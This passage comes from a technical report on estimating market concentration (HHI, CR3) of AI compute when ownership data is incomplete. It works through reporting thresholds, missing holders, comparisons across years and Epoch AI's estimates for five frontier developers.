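| Count of small holders and a Pareto curve | 1,160 to 2,090 | The Pareto being right |
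| Count alone | 770 to 2,578 | A complete count |
| Pareto curve alone | 114 to 2,259 | The Pareto being right and a guess at the smallest holding |
| Nothing | 0 to 2,578 | Complete reports above the threshold |

The table leaves out calibration because its error depends on how much small holders differ from large ones, which the analyst can't observe. An outside total known to within 10% gave a range of 1,364 to 2,086, about the same as the range from a random sample of five.

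Sampling is the best choice for a regulator with legal power to ask companies below the reporting threshold for figures. Drawing the sample requires a list of these companies, which also gives their number. An outside analyst usually can't sample, but can ask the regulator to publish that number, which reveals no company's holdings. If neither a sample nor a count is available, it is best to report the uncorrected HHI as an upper bound and label any extrapolation from a fitted curve as a scenario.

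## Find large holders that are missing or only partly counted

Leaving out small holders makes the HHI too high, but leaving out large holders, or part of what they have, can push it either way. An outside total doesn't correct this error, because it shows how much compute is missing but not who has it. Not knowing who has it matters little when every missing holder is small, but if some of it belongs to the largest companies, counting it can change both the HHI and their ranking.

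### Thresholds on single clusters

Suppose a rule requires reports only on clusters of at least 100 units. Company A has one cluster of 200 units and another 400 units in sites below the threshold, while B and C have one cluster of 200 units each. All three report 200 units, which gives an HHI of 3,333. But A has 600 of the 1,000 units in the market, so the true HHI is 4,400.

The same rule can make the HHI too high. Suppose A has a single cluster of 400 units, while B and C each have one cluster of 100 units and 200 more in sites too small to be reported. The reported holdings are 400, 100 and 100 units, which give an HHI of 5,000. The true holdings are 400, 300 and 300, which give an HHI of 3,400.

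| | A has the small sites | B and C have the small sites |
|---|---|---|
| True holdings of A, B and C | 600, 200, 200 | 400, 300, 300 |
| Reported holdings | 200, 200, 200 | 400, 100, 100 |
| True HHI | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| HHI of the reports | 3,333 | 5,000 |
| Range with an outside total, if only small holders are missing | 1,200 to 1,600 | 1,800 to 2,200 |
| Range with an outside total, if anyone may have the missing compute | 1,200 to 4,400 | 1,800 to 6,600 |

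The reports miss 400 units in both cases, so an analyst with a correct outside total would calculate the same coverage of 60%. The usual correction then gives a range that is far too low. In the first case, the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the estimate from the uncorrected reports.

The lower bound is still valid, because no company's reported compute can exceed what it really has. The upper bound fails because it assumes that the missing compute belongs to companies with less than 100 units each. Without that assumption, the HHI is highest if the largest reported holder has all the missing compute. On the 0 to 1 scale,

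HHI ≤ Σsᵢ² + 2s₁u + u²,

where sᵢ is a company's reported compute divided by the outside total, s₁ is the largest of these shares, and u is the missing share of the market. This bound is safe, but the resulting range is usually too wide to be useful.

A regulator can avoid most of the problem by requiring any company with one qualifying cluster to report all its compute. The reports in both examples would then be complete. Companies with no cluster above the threshold would still be missing, however large their totals.

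In practice, the choice of unit can leave out a large holder. At the end of November 2026, the largest site on Epoch AI's list was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 1.48 million H100e. The next four belonged to Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In a register of only these five sites, SpaceXAI would have 30% of the compute and Google none, although Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

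SpaceXAI ranks high by site because it keeps nearly all its chips in two places. But Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it had between a seventh and a quarter as much Nvidia compute as each of the four largest owners.

Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and that its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 by September. A register that included Abilene but none of Oracle's other sites would have missed roughly half of those purchases. This comparison ignores the delay between buying chips and installing them.

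### Affiliates and companies that stay below the threshold

Affiliates that report separately can distort the HHI even when no compute is missing. Suppose company A's 600 units belong to three subsidiaries with one cluster of 200 units each, and B and C have 200 units each as before. The register then contains all 1,000 units but shows five holders with 20% each, so its HHI is 2,000 instead of 4,400. Comparing the register with an outside total would not reveal the error, because the totals would match. The analyst has to group the entries by parent company before calculating the HHI.

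Companies may also have a reason to stay below a threshold, since reporting costs money and can reveal their plans. A company that wants 110 units could build two clusters of 55. The US proposal of 2024 defined a cluster by the speed of its connections, and under a rule like that the company might avoid reporting just by linking the two halves more slowly.

A register that starts at the threshold can't show whether this is happening. The regulator would need to record clusters from a lower limit, such as 50 units, while the main duties still started at 100. An unusually large number of clusters just below 100 would then suggest avoidance. Suppose the register has 12 clusters between 60 and 70 units, 10 between 70 and 80, and 8 between 80 and 90, but 17 between 90 and 100 and only 2 between 100 and 110. From the trend, the regulator would expect about 7 and 6 in the last two groups, so there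 are ten more than expected just below the threshold and four fewer just above it. Four of the extra ten could be clusters kept just under 100, and the other six could be parts of larger clusters.

Such a pattern can have innocent causes, such as a standard size for buildings or power connections. The analyst can check whether the same excess existed before the rule, or exists in countries without one. If the register names owners, the analyst can also add up each owner's clusters to find companies that are large despite having only small clusters.

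### Lists that depend on voluntary disclosure

A dataset that relies on public announcements can miss large holders that prefer not to announce anything. Pilz and colleagues examined this problem by comparing their dataset, which has an overall coverage of only 10 to 20%, with estimates of chip production, companies' chip stocks and China's total computing power, and with a list of the largest training runs.

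The dataset covered about 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It had a plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Nvidia and AMD can attract customers by publicizing large systems, while Google gains little from announcing chips it uses itself. Companies may also announce only their largest systems, or say nothing so that competitors can't judge their position.

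The table shows their comparison of eight companies at about the end of 2024. The shares are calculated from the chip counts, using the midpoint of the range for Microsoft.

| Company | Chips in public estimates | Chips in the dataset | Coverage | Share in public estimates | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14 to 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% | 15% | 44% |
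| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% | 14% | 2% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 200,000 | 0 | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 23 or 33% | 8% | 17% |
| Google, without TPUs | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% | 7% | 2% |

The HHI for these eight companies is about 3,400 using the dataset's counts and about 1,600 using the public estimates. CR3 is 95% in the dataset and 58% in the public estimates. Meta is the largest holder in the dataset, but Microsoft had nearly twice as many chips as Meta according to the public estimates.

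Small missing holders can't explain the dataset's low coverage. The dataset includes about 15% of the eight companies' chips, but Microsoft alone has 29% of them, so a list that left out only the smallest holders would have much higher coverage. The usual correction also fails badly. Dividing the dataset's counts by the public total of about 2.28 million chips lowers the HHI to 76, and allowing for small missing holders, with a threshold of 2,000 chips, raises it only to 83.

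The public estimates are also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues' row for CoreWeave is inconsistent, because it gives 57,000 as 23% of 175,000, when it is 33%. The 23% matches the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave reported in total. Epoch AI's later analysis suggests that nearly all of these were H100s or H200s, so 250,000 seems the better number. Using it lowers the HHI only from about 1,630 to 1,580. Microsoft's range affects the HHI more. With CoreWeave at 175,000, the HHI is about 1,440 at the low end of that range and 1,860 at the high end.

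The figures for Google, Amazon and Tencent cover only chips bought in 2024. Google's figure also omits TPUs, which make up most of its compute. If the TPUs it had at the time were equivalent to 500,000 H100s, for example, Google would have about as much compute as Microsoft. The HHI would still be about 1,640, because the larger total would offset Google's larger share. The HHI can therefore be about right even when the ranking of holders is wrong.

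A company can have a zero in the table even if it disclosed something. Pilz and colleagues found two Tencent systems but couldn't determine their hardware or performance. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which describes the same dataset, gives Amazon's coverage as 10% instead of zero. The difference may come from clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 without saying whether the chips were on one campus. Pilz and colleagues excluded systems when this was unclear, and 20,000 is 10% of the public estimate for Amazon.

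Pilz and colleagues chose not to analyze individual companies' shares, because uneven coverage would affect them too much. They warn that adding a single system can noticeably change the distribution. They published shares for countries, which they could check against other data, and for the public and private sectors. Companies had about 80% of the computing power in the dataset in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. Governments are usually more open about their systems than companies are, so the true private share was probably even higher in 2025. There is no similar way to tell whether Microsoft's share is too high or too low.

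Epoch AI removed the names of the Chinese systems in its public dataset and rounded their figures to one significant digit to protect its sources. Without the names, an analyst calculating company shares can't add up the systems that belong to one company. The rounding can also make a system look a third larger or smaller than it is.

### The same problem with listed companies

Economists have measured how inaccurate concentration figures can be when they come from an incomplete list of companies. Many studies of American industries calculate concentration from Compustat, a database of company accounts, because it is updated much more often than the government's economic census. But Compustat covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out large private companies while including small listed ones.

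*The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2009) found a correlation of only 13% between industry concentration measured with Compustat data and with census data. The paper also repeated several earlier studies with census data and no longer found the significant relationships they reported. *The trouble with approximating industry concentration from Compustat* (Keil, 2017) reached a similar conclusion with later data, calling the correlation between the two versions of the HHI "vanishingly low".

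Decker and Williams (2023), in *A note on industry concentration measurement*, extended the comparison beyond manufacturing and tested whether an outside estimate of total industry sales would help. When they calculated each company's share of the listed companies' sales, correlations with the census were generally below 0.2. They then divided the same companies' sales by the government's estimate of all sales in the industry. The correlation was 0.25 to 0.37 for CR4 over five census years, but only 0.09 to 0.16 for the HHI in the four years with data.

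In about 70% of the most narrowly defined industries, Compustat has four companies or fewer, so CR4 calculated from Compustat alone is 100% whatever the real market looks like. Using the outside total helped with this serious flaw, but it couldn't add the missing private companies or correct the sales figures of the listed ones. Compustat assigns all of a company's sales to one industry and may include sales by its foreign operations. In a fifth of industries, the listed companies' sales were larger than the government's total for the whole industry.

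An analyst could make the same mistake by dividing an American company's worldwide compute by the compute located in the United States. If the reported holdings add up to more than the outside total, the definitions probably don't match. A sum below the total doesn't prove that the definitions match, because including the missing holders might push it above the total.

These correlations show that replacing the total can leave most of the error in place when the list has the wrong companies or the wrong amounts. They don't indicate how large the error would be for compute, because they compare hundreds of industries and some of the disagreement comes from incompatible industry codes, which wouldn't affect a single worldwide market for AI chips.

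### Scale up by known coverage

If the analyst knows what fraction of each company's compute a list covers, they can estimate the company's total by dividing the listed amount by that fraction. Using the same fraction for every company leaves their shares unchanged. For example, dividing all the counts in Pilz and colleagues' dataset by 15% makes them nearly seven times as large, but the HHI is still 3,400.

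Coverage by company is more useful, but it has to come from separate information. Pilz and colleagues calculated Meta's coverage by dividing the 149,000 chips in the dataset by the public estimate of 350,000. Dividing 149,000 by that coverage returns the public estimate, so an analyst who has that estimate doesn't need the dataset. An analyst could instead use coverage from another source, such as an earlier year for which the company published its total, if the company's disclosure habits have stayed the same.

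Small errors in the coverage estimate also matter more when coverage is low. Google's 8,000 chips would scale to 160,000 at 5% coverage but to about 267,000 at 3%. Scaling doesn't work for Amazon, Apple and Tencent because their listed holdings and coverage are both zero, as with companies that have no chance of being selected in a survey.

Suppose the analyst scales the other five companies' holdings perfectly. The HHI falls from 3,400 to about 2,580, still well above the 1,600 for all eight. With an outside total of 2.28 million chips, the five companies add about 1,390 points, and the remaining 610,000 chips would add at most 720 more, if one company had them all. The HHI is therefore between about 1,390 and 2,100. An outside total is useful again here because, after scaling, all the missing compute belongs to companies that aren't on the list.

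### Match several lists

Two incomplete lists can help to estimate how many clusters exist, a method known as capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many in the next catch have marks. If one list has 50 clusters, another has 40, and 20 appear on both, then the first list found half of the clusters on the second. If it also found half of all clusters, there must be 100. In general,

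estimated number = clusters on list 1 × clusters on list 2 ÷ clusters on both.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a cluster more likely to be on the other. Lists of compute usually violate this assumption, because a cluster that its owner has publicized is easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 50 publicized clusters and 50 secret ones. Each list includes 80% of the publicized clusters and 20% of the secret ones, so each has 50 clusters. On average, 32 publicized and 2 secret clusters appear on both. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, when the true total is 100. If neither list included any secret clusters, the estimate would be only 50.

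Epoch AI maintains both the GPU clusters dataset, which comes from Pilz and colleagues' work, and the newer list of large data centers. Comparing them would probably give too low an estimate, because Epoch AI used the first to find sites for the second, such as the one in Abilene. News reports and company announcements are also important sources for both.

Matching entries is also difficult. The older dataset records each campus separately, while the newer list generally combines buildings less than 10 kilometers apart. Epoch AI also creates a new entry in the older dataset when an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips. An analyst who counts the old and new entries separately, or fails to recognize the same site on both lists, will miscount the clusters.

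Satellite images are a better source for a second list because they don't depend on what owners choose to announce. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio, Epoch AI found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But its search prioritizes large sites, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and it warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together have significant compute. Its list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, so total compute could be 1.3 to 3.3 times the listed amount.

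The HHI requires each owner's total compute, which even a perfect estimate of the number of clusters wouldn't provide. Applying the method to each owner separately leaves very few sites to compare. If two lists each have three of a company's sites, the estimated total is nine sites when one is on both lists and 4.5 when two are. The method gives no estimate for a company with no sites on one of the lists. For most owners, matching lists is therefore more useful for finding missing sites than for calculating a total.

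### Check holdings against spending and power

If a list shows no chips for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers, the list is almost certainly incomplete. Spending can also reveal smaller errors. Epoch AI initially estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Keeping that share constant in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even as Meta was investing more in AI. Epoch AI thought this was unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

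This check is only approximate. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending in 2025, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, but the figures it adopted were nearly a fifth higher, at 13% and 21%. The method works less well for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Oracle leases its data centers, so a larger share of its capital spending goes to computing equipment than at a company that builds them.

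Prices can help identify a doubtful report. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. According to Epoch AI, that many chips would typically cost about $20 billion, including networking. The larger figure may have included other equipment or a later expansion. An analyst who divided $40 billion by the usual price would have credited Oracle with about twice the reported number of chips.

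Power gives a more direct estimate, especially when a company discloses the capacity of all its data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 864 H100e per megawatt of power for computing equipment. Multiplying this ratio by the 850 megawatts CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 gives 734,000 H100e, only 6% below Epoch AI's more detailed estimate of the company's running fleet.

The result depends on which chips the company uses. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run about 680 H100s or about 480 of the newer B200s, which count as roughly 1,200 H100e. If the chips are unknown, compute estimates based on the same power capacity could therefore differ by nearly a factor of two.

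When owners don't disclose a site's power capacity, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It expects its estimates of a site's computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon was also missing from Pilz and colleagues' chip counts, so two quite different methods have trouble measuring its compute.

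Even a rough estimate for a missing company is much better than counting it as zero. Suppose the analyst has correct figures for the five companies in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, but knows only that Amazon, Apple and Tencent each have between 100,000 and 300,000 chips, based on their spending or power. The HHI is then between about 1,500 and 1,930, a range that includes the 1,630 from the public estimates. Leaving the three companies out gives 2,580.

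## Compare estimates from different years

A reporting threshold that stays the same while holdings grow can make concentration appear to fall. Suppose every company in the invented market triples its compute each year, and the threshold stays at 40 units. No company's share changes, so the true HHI is 1,670 every year. The twenty small companies have 10 units each in the first year and 30 in the second, so only the five large ones report, and the reported HHI is 2,578 in both years. In the third year the small companies have 90 units each and must report too, so the reported HHI drops by about a third, to 1,670.

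The reported total is also misleading. It rises from 800 to 2,400 to 9,000 units, so growth seems to speed up from 3x to 3.75x per year.

A jump from 5 to 25 reporting companies would probably make an analyst suspicious, but the effect is harder to notice when the small companies differ in size. If ten of them start with 4 units, six with 10 and four with 25, they cross the threshold in groups. The true HHI is 1,683 throughout, but the reported HHI over four years is 2,578, 2,068, 1,824 and 1,683, which looks like a steady decline of about 13% a year.

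AI compute has grown nearly this fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 2.5 million H100e by the end of March 2024. On the 8-bit reading, the threshold in that year's US proposal was about 2% of this total, but 0.25% of the total at the end of 2025. If such a rule had applied to companies' total holdings, a company at the end of 2025 would have had to report with an eighth of the share of the total needed in March 2024.

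### Thresholds tied to the largest holder

A threshold can instead be a fixed fraction of the largest holding. In the invented market, 40 units is 13.3% of the largest company's 300. A threshold set at that fraction would triple each year along with all the holdings, so the same five companies would always report. The reported HHI would stay at 2,578, which is too high, but the forecaster would correctly see no trend.

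This kind of threshold fails when the leader grows faster than everyone else. Suppose the threshold is 3% of the largest holding, which is initially 9 units, so all 25 companies report. The leader then grows from 300 to 400 units while the others stay the same. The threshold rises to 12 units, and the twenty small companies drop off the list. The true HHI rises by 289 points, from 1,670 to 1,959, but the reported HHI rises by 1,231 points, to 2,901. Reported compute falls from 1,000 to 900 units, although actual compute rises to 1,100.

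Pilz and colleagues apply their threshold, 1% of the leading system's performance, only when a system first becomes operational. As the threshold rises, older systems stay in the dataset and only new ones must meet it. The performance of leading systems doubled about every nine months. On that trend, a system that opened with 2% of the leader's performance would have been too small to qualify if it had opened a year later.

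A rule like this can miss new companies. Suppose that in the year the leader grows to 400 units, ten companies enter the market with 10 units each. The new companies don't qualify for the list, but the original 25 stay on it. The true HHI falls from 1,670 to 1,653, while the HHI of the list rises to 1,959.

The dataset's low coverage can also create false trends. China's share of the dataset's computing power grew from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise to 40% was real or an artifact of what they could find.

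### What the number of reporters shows

Under a fixed threshold, the number of reporting companies grows whenever all companies grow, so an increase does not necessarily mean that the market is opening up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) shows how large this effect could be for AI models, whose size it measures by the number of operations used in training. The table gives its median forecasts. The annual additions are approximate because they are differences between year-end medians.

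| Year | Models above 10²⁵ operations, total at year end | Added during the year | Models above 10²⁶, total at year end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 15 |

The number of new models above the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is forecast to more than double between 2025 and 2028, while the number close in compute to the largest model barely changes. These forecasts are uncertain. The estimate for 2028 is 165 models above the threshold, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

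Kumar and Manning first project all the compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1 times a year. They assume in 2025 and 2026, 40% of it goes to training released models, and 30% in later years. The largest model gets between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They divide the rest according to a pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models in each size class together used about ten times as much compute as those in the class ten times smaller.

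This pattern is defined relative to the largest model, and Kumar and Manning assume it stays the same in every future year. The stable count in the last column therefore follows largely from their assumptions, as it does in the invented market when every company triples. The historical counts were less stable, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest from 2020 to 2023. For 2024 their method gives 31, about twice the later forecasts. The largest 2024 model in their data, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used less training compute than the largest of 2023, which presumably put more models within a factor of ten of it.

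The forecast has done reasonably well so far, but the checks are weak. Its 90% intervals contain all the counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data from those years. By April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations, including six from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast range of 32 to 64. Only two models were above 10²⁶ in April, and the forecast range for the end of the year was 3 to 11.

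The forecast was also for no models above 10²⁷ before 2026 and zero to five by the end of that year. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That fits the forecast, although a developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

Selection also affects the underlying data. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which includes a model only if it meets a criterion such as wide use, more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. They note that such a database misses few of the largest models but more of the much smaller ones. The threshold of 10²⁵ was a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run in 2023 and is a fiftieth of that used for Grok 4. Counts of models above the threshold may therefore become less complete over time, which would hide part of the growth in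 their number.

### Make the years comparable

The reports from the invented market, with every company tripling each year, give a flat trend after either of two corrections:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Threshold as a share of the market (τ) | 4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Reported HHI | 2,578 | 2,578 | 1,670 |
| HHI with τ held at 4% | 2,578 | 2,578 | 2,578 |
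| HHI with an outside total | 1,650 to 1,730 | 1,650 to 1,677 | 1,670 |

To hold τ constant, the analyst takes its highest value from any year and drops holders below that share in every other year. In the third year, 4% of the market is 360 units, so the analyst drops the twenty companies with 90 units. This discards good data, but nobody can recover the data on small holders missing from the earlier years. Calculating τ requires an estimate of the market total. Without one, the analyst can compare the same number of top companies each year, such as the largest five.

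However, holding τ constant can hide a real change. Suppose the number of small companies with 1% of the market each rises from twenty to thirty, and the five large companies' combined share falls to 70%, with their relative sizes unchanged. All five are still above 4%, so the reported HHI is 2,578 in both years, while the true HHI falls from 1,670 to about 1,290.

An outside total for each year would reveal that fall, so it is the better correction when the totals are reliable. The totals need to come from the same source and be calculated the same way. If T is 10% too high in every year, all the HHIs are about 17% too low, but the trend is still nearly right. If T is 10% too low in the first year and 10% too high in the second, the HHI of an unchanged market appears to fall by more than 600 points.

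The analyst should calculate a range for each year before fitting a trend, because a line through the central estimates doesn't reflect how far off each could be. But overlapping ranges don't prove that nothing changed, because the years may share errors. A simulation can account for shared errors by drawing each one once per run, applying it to all years, and fitting a trend. The spread of the fitted trends across runs shows how much of the apparent change the errors could explain.

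### The share of the five largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. A reporting threshold can't have caused this rise, because the world total comes from chip sales and includes owners too small to name. But the chips in the data changed, because Epoch AI's sales estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chip designers. Epoch AI starts the ownership series in 2024 because the shares were unstable with less than a year of data on Google's TPUs.

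Missing early chips affect the 2024 figure much more than the end-of-2025 figure, because the recorded total was only about 2.5 million H100e in 2024, compared with about 20 million at the end of 2025. Google owned all the missing TPUs and Amazon owned all the missing Amazon chips, so leaving them out makes the five companies' early share too low and exaggerates the rise. The five would need about 820,000 H100e of missing chips to account for the whole rise. That equals nearly 6 million of Google's TPU v4 chips, and the sales data include only about 260,000 of those from late 2022 on. Missing TPUs alone are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole rise.

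Amazon's older chips could explain more of the rise. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Amazon added 48,000 H100e of these chips in the first quarter of 2024. If it had added as many in each quarter of 2022 and 2023, the early share would be about 68% and the rise less than 4 points instead of 8. But Huawei and AMD chips from before 2024 are also missing, and most of those probably belonged to other owners. Extending Huawei's sales and those of AMD's older chips back in the same way lowers the early share to about 60% and makes the rise nearly 11 points. These assumptions are crude, since sales were probably lower in 2022, but they show that the missing chips don't all change the trend in the same direction.

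The early ownership estimates are a more serious weakness. More than half of the compute recorded by March 2024 was in Nvidia chips sold before 2024. Epoch AI divides these among owners by extending analysts' 2024 estimates backwards, which gives the five companies roughly half. If they had bought about two-thirds, their combined share of all compute wouldn't have risen. Nothing in Epoch AI's sources suggests an error that large, but an error half that size would cut the rise to about 4 points.

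There is also evidence that the rise was real. Chips designed by Google and Amazon grew from about 18% of the recorded compute to about 25%, which by itself would add some 3 points to the five companies' share. The other 5 points imply that the five companies' share of the remaining compute also rose, from about 55% to about 61%. Nvidia's disclosures support this in part. Cloud providers accounted for about 45% of its data center revenue in the quarter ending July 2024, and large cloud providers for about 50% a year later. Neither figure includes Meta. Epoch AI raised some companies' shares for 2025 partly to match these disclosures. Overall, the evidence favors a real increase, but its size could easily be several points more or less than 8.

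Mixing editions of the data would add another error. In April 2026, Epoch AI first reported a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. It then corrected the double counting of Oracle's chips, which probably explains why both figures are now higher. An analyst who took the starting figure from the first edition and the final figure from the current one would report a rise of 11 points.

The trend may not continue. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the five companies, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of their share of Nvidia's data center revenue for that quarter to 53%. The five companies own about 60% of all Nvidia compute, so more quarters like that would reduce their share of it. Epoch AI also expects Anthropic to buy 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. This would change who owns the chips, but it may change who uses them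 much less, because Anthropic already rents TPUs from Google. Epoch AI has since added the Chinese chip designer Cambricon to its sales data, which could slightly lower the five companies' share of total compute in later editions even if nobody's holdings change.

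## Estimate concentration among frontier developers

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 give an HHI of about 2,220 for the compute that the five frontier developers use, equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size. The three largest use 74% of that compute (CR3). Chips count toward the developer that uses them, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as OpenAI's.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of the five | Squared share, in HHI points |
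|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251 to 2.185 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008 to 2.549 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842 to 1.717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606 to 1.638 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551 to 0.700 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6.127 | | 100% | 2,219 |

These figures come from Epoch AI's announcement of the dataset. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Using the higher figure would lower the HHI by 8 points. Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release of September 3, 2026.

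An HHI among five holders can't be lower than 2,000, so any list of five would be above the 1,800 line. Only 220 points of the 2,220 figure reflect differences in size between the holders.

### How Epoch AI builds the estimates

The estimate for OpenAI is the most direct because the company has disclosed its data center capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's fleet grew. It allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e.

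Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic also starts from power, but the figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors. Epoch AI gives this figure a wide margin of error because OpenAI may be biased about a rival. It assumes about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips.

The memo gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. One of Epoch AI's explanations is that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year. Anthropic's IPO filing supports this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for the full year covers the same costs,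 it spent nearly twice as much in the second half.

The filing's spending figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate, though the filing doesn't give Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts or its mix of chips. Spending rose again to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which suggests an annual rate of about $12.6 billion at the turn of the year. At $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, the range of prices in a 2025 survey that Epoch AI cites, this would pay for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. This range is somewhat below Epoch AI's median but within its interval.

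For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's fleet of about 5 million H100e and estimates that 69% of it was running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of the running fleet, with an interval of 32% to 67%.

Epoch AI's estimate for Meta has a similar basis. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest to systems that recommend posts and choose advertisements. It describes this split as rough because Meta doesn't publish one. Epoch AI also adds about 90,000 H100e for cloud capacity that Meta may have been renting by then.

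SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because nearly all of it is in two data centers, Colossus 1 and 2, whose chip counts SpaceX has disclosed. The main uncertainties are how much of an expansion at Colossus 2 was running by the end of the year and how much cloud capacity SpaceXAI still rented.

### What the intervals do to the HHI

DeepMind has the widest interval in absolute terms. With DeepMind at the top of its interval, the HHI is about 2,450. With DeepMind at the bottom, the HHI is 2,219, the same as at the median, because DeepMind is then closer in size to most of the other developers, which lowers the HHI, but OpenAI has a larger share, which raises it by the same amount. Moving any one of the other four developers to either end of its interval gives an HHI between about 2,160 and 2,340.

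Setting all five estimates to their most equal and least equal combinations gives a range of about 2,060 to 2,810. A simulation would give a narrower 90% range, because the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the least favorable way.

The ranking is less certain than the HHI. OpenAI's and DeepMind's intervals overlap so much that either could have been the largest. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

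### A threshold of 1 million H100e

If a rule required only developers using at least 1 million H100e to report, then at the medians, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would report, and their HHI would be about 3,410. The rule would leave out 26% of the five developers' compute, and the HHI would be too high by a factor of 1.54.

Meta Superintelligence Labs, with an estimated 996,000 H100e, would fall just below the threshold of 1 million. With 4,000 more, it would also report, and the HHI would be about 2,620. A 0.4% difference in one estimate would therefore change the HHI by 800 points. Meta's interval runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million, so it is uncertain whether it would have had to report. Anthropic's interval also includes the threshold. If both were below it, only OpenAI and DeepMind would report, and the HHI would be about 5,010.

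Dividing the three reported amounts by the five developers' total of 6.127 million H100e removes most of this sensitivity. The HHI is then bounded between about 1,850 and 2,280, a range that includes the value of 2,220 for all five developers.

A fixed threshold at this level would also make comparisons over time useless. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five had between 203,000 and 420,000 H100e each at the end of 2024, so none would have reported. Their HHI was about 2,195, almost the same as a year later, although their combined compute more than quadrupled over that year.

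### Developers missing from the list

Epoch AI's list leaves out the Chinese laboratories and all smaller developers, so the HHI of 2,220 measures only how evenly five large American developers divide the compute they use. Adding ten developers with 50,000 H100e each would lower the HHI to about 1,900, and adding ten with 100,000 each would lower it to about 1,660.

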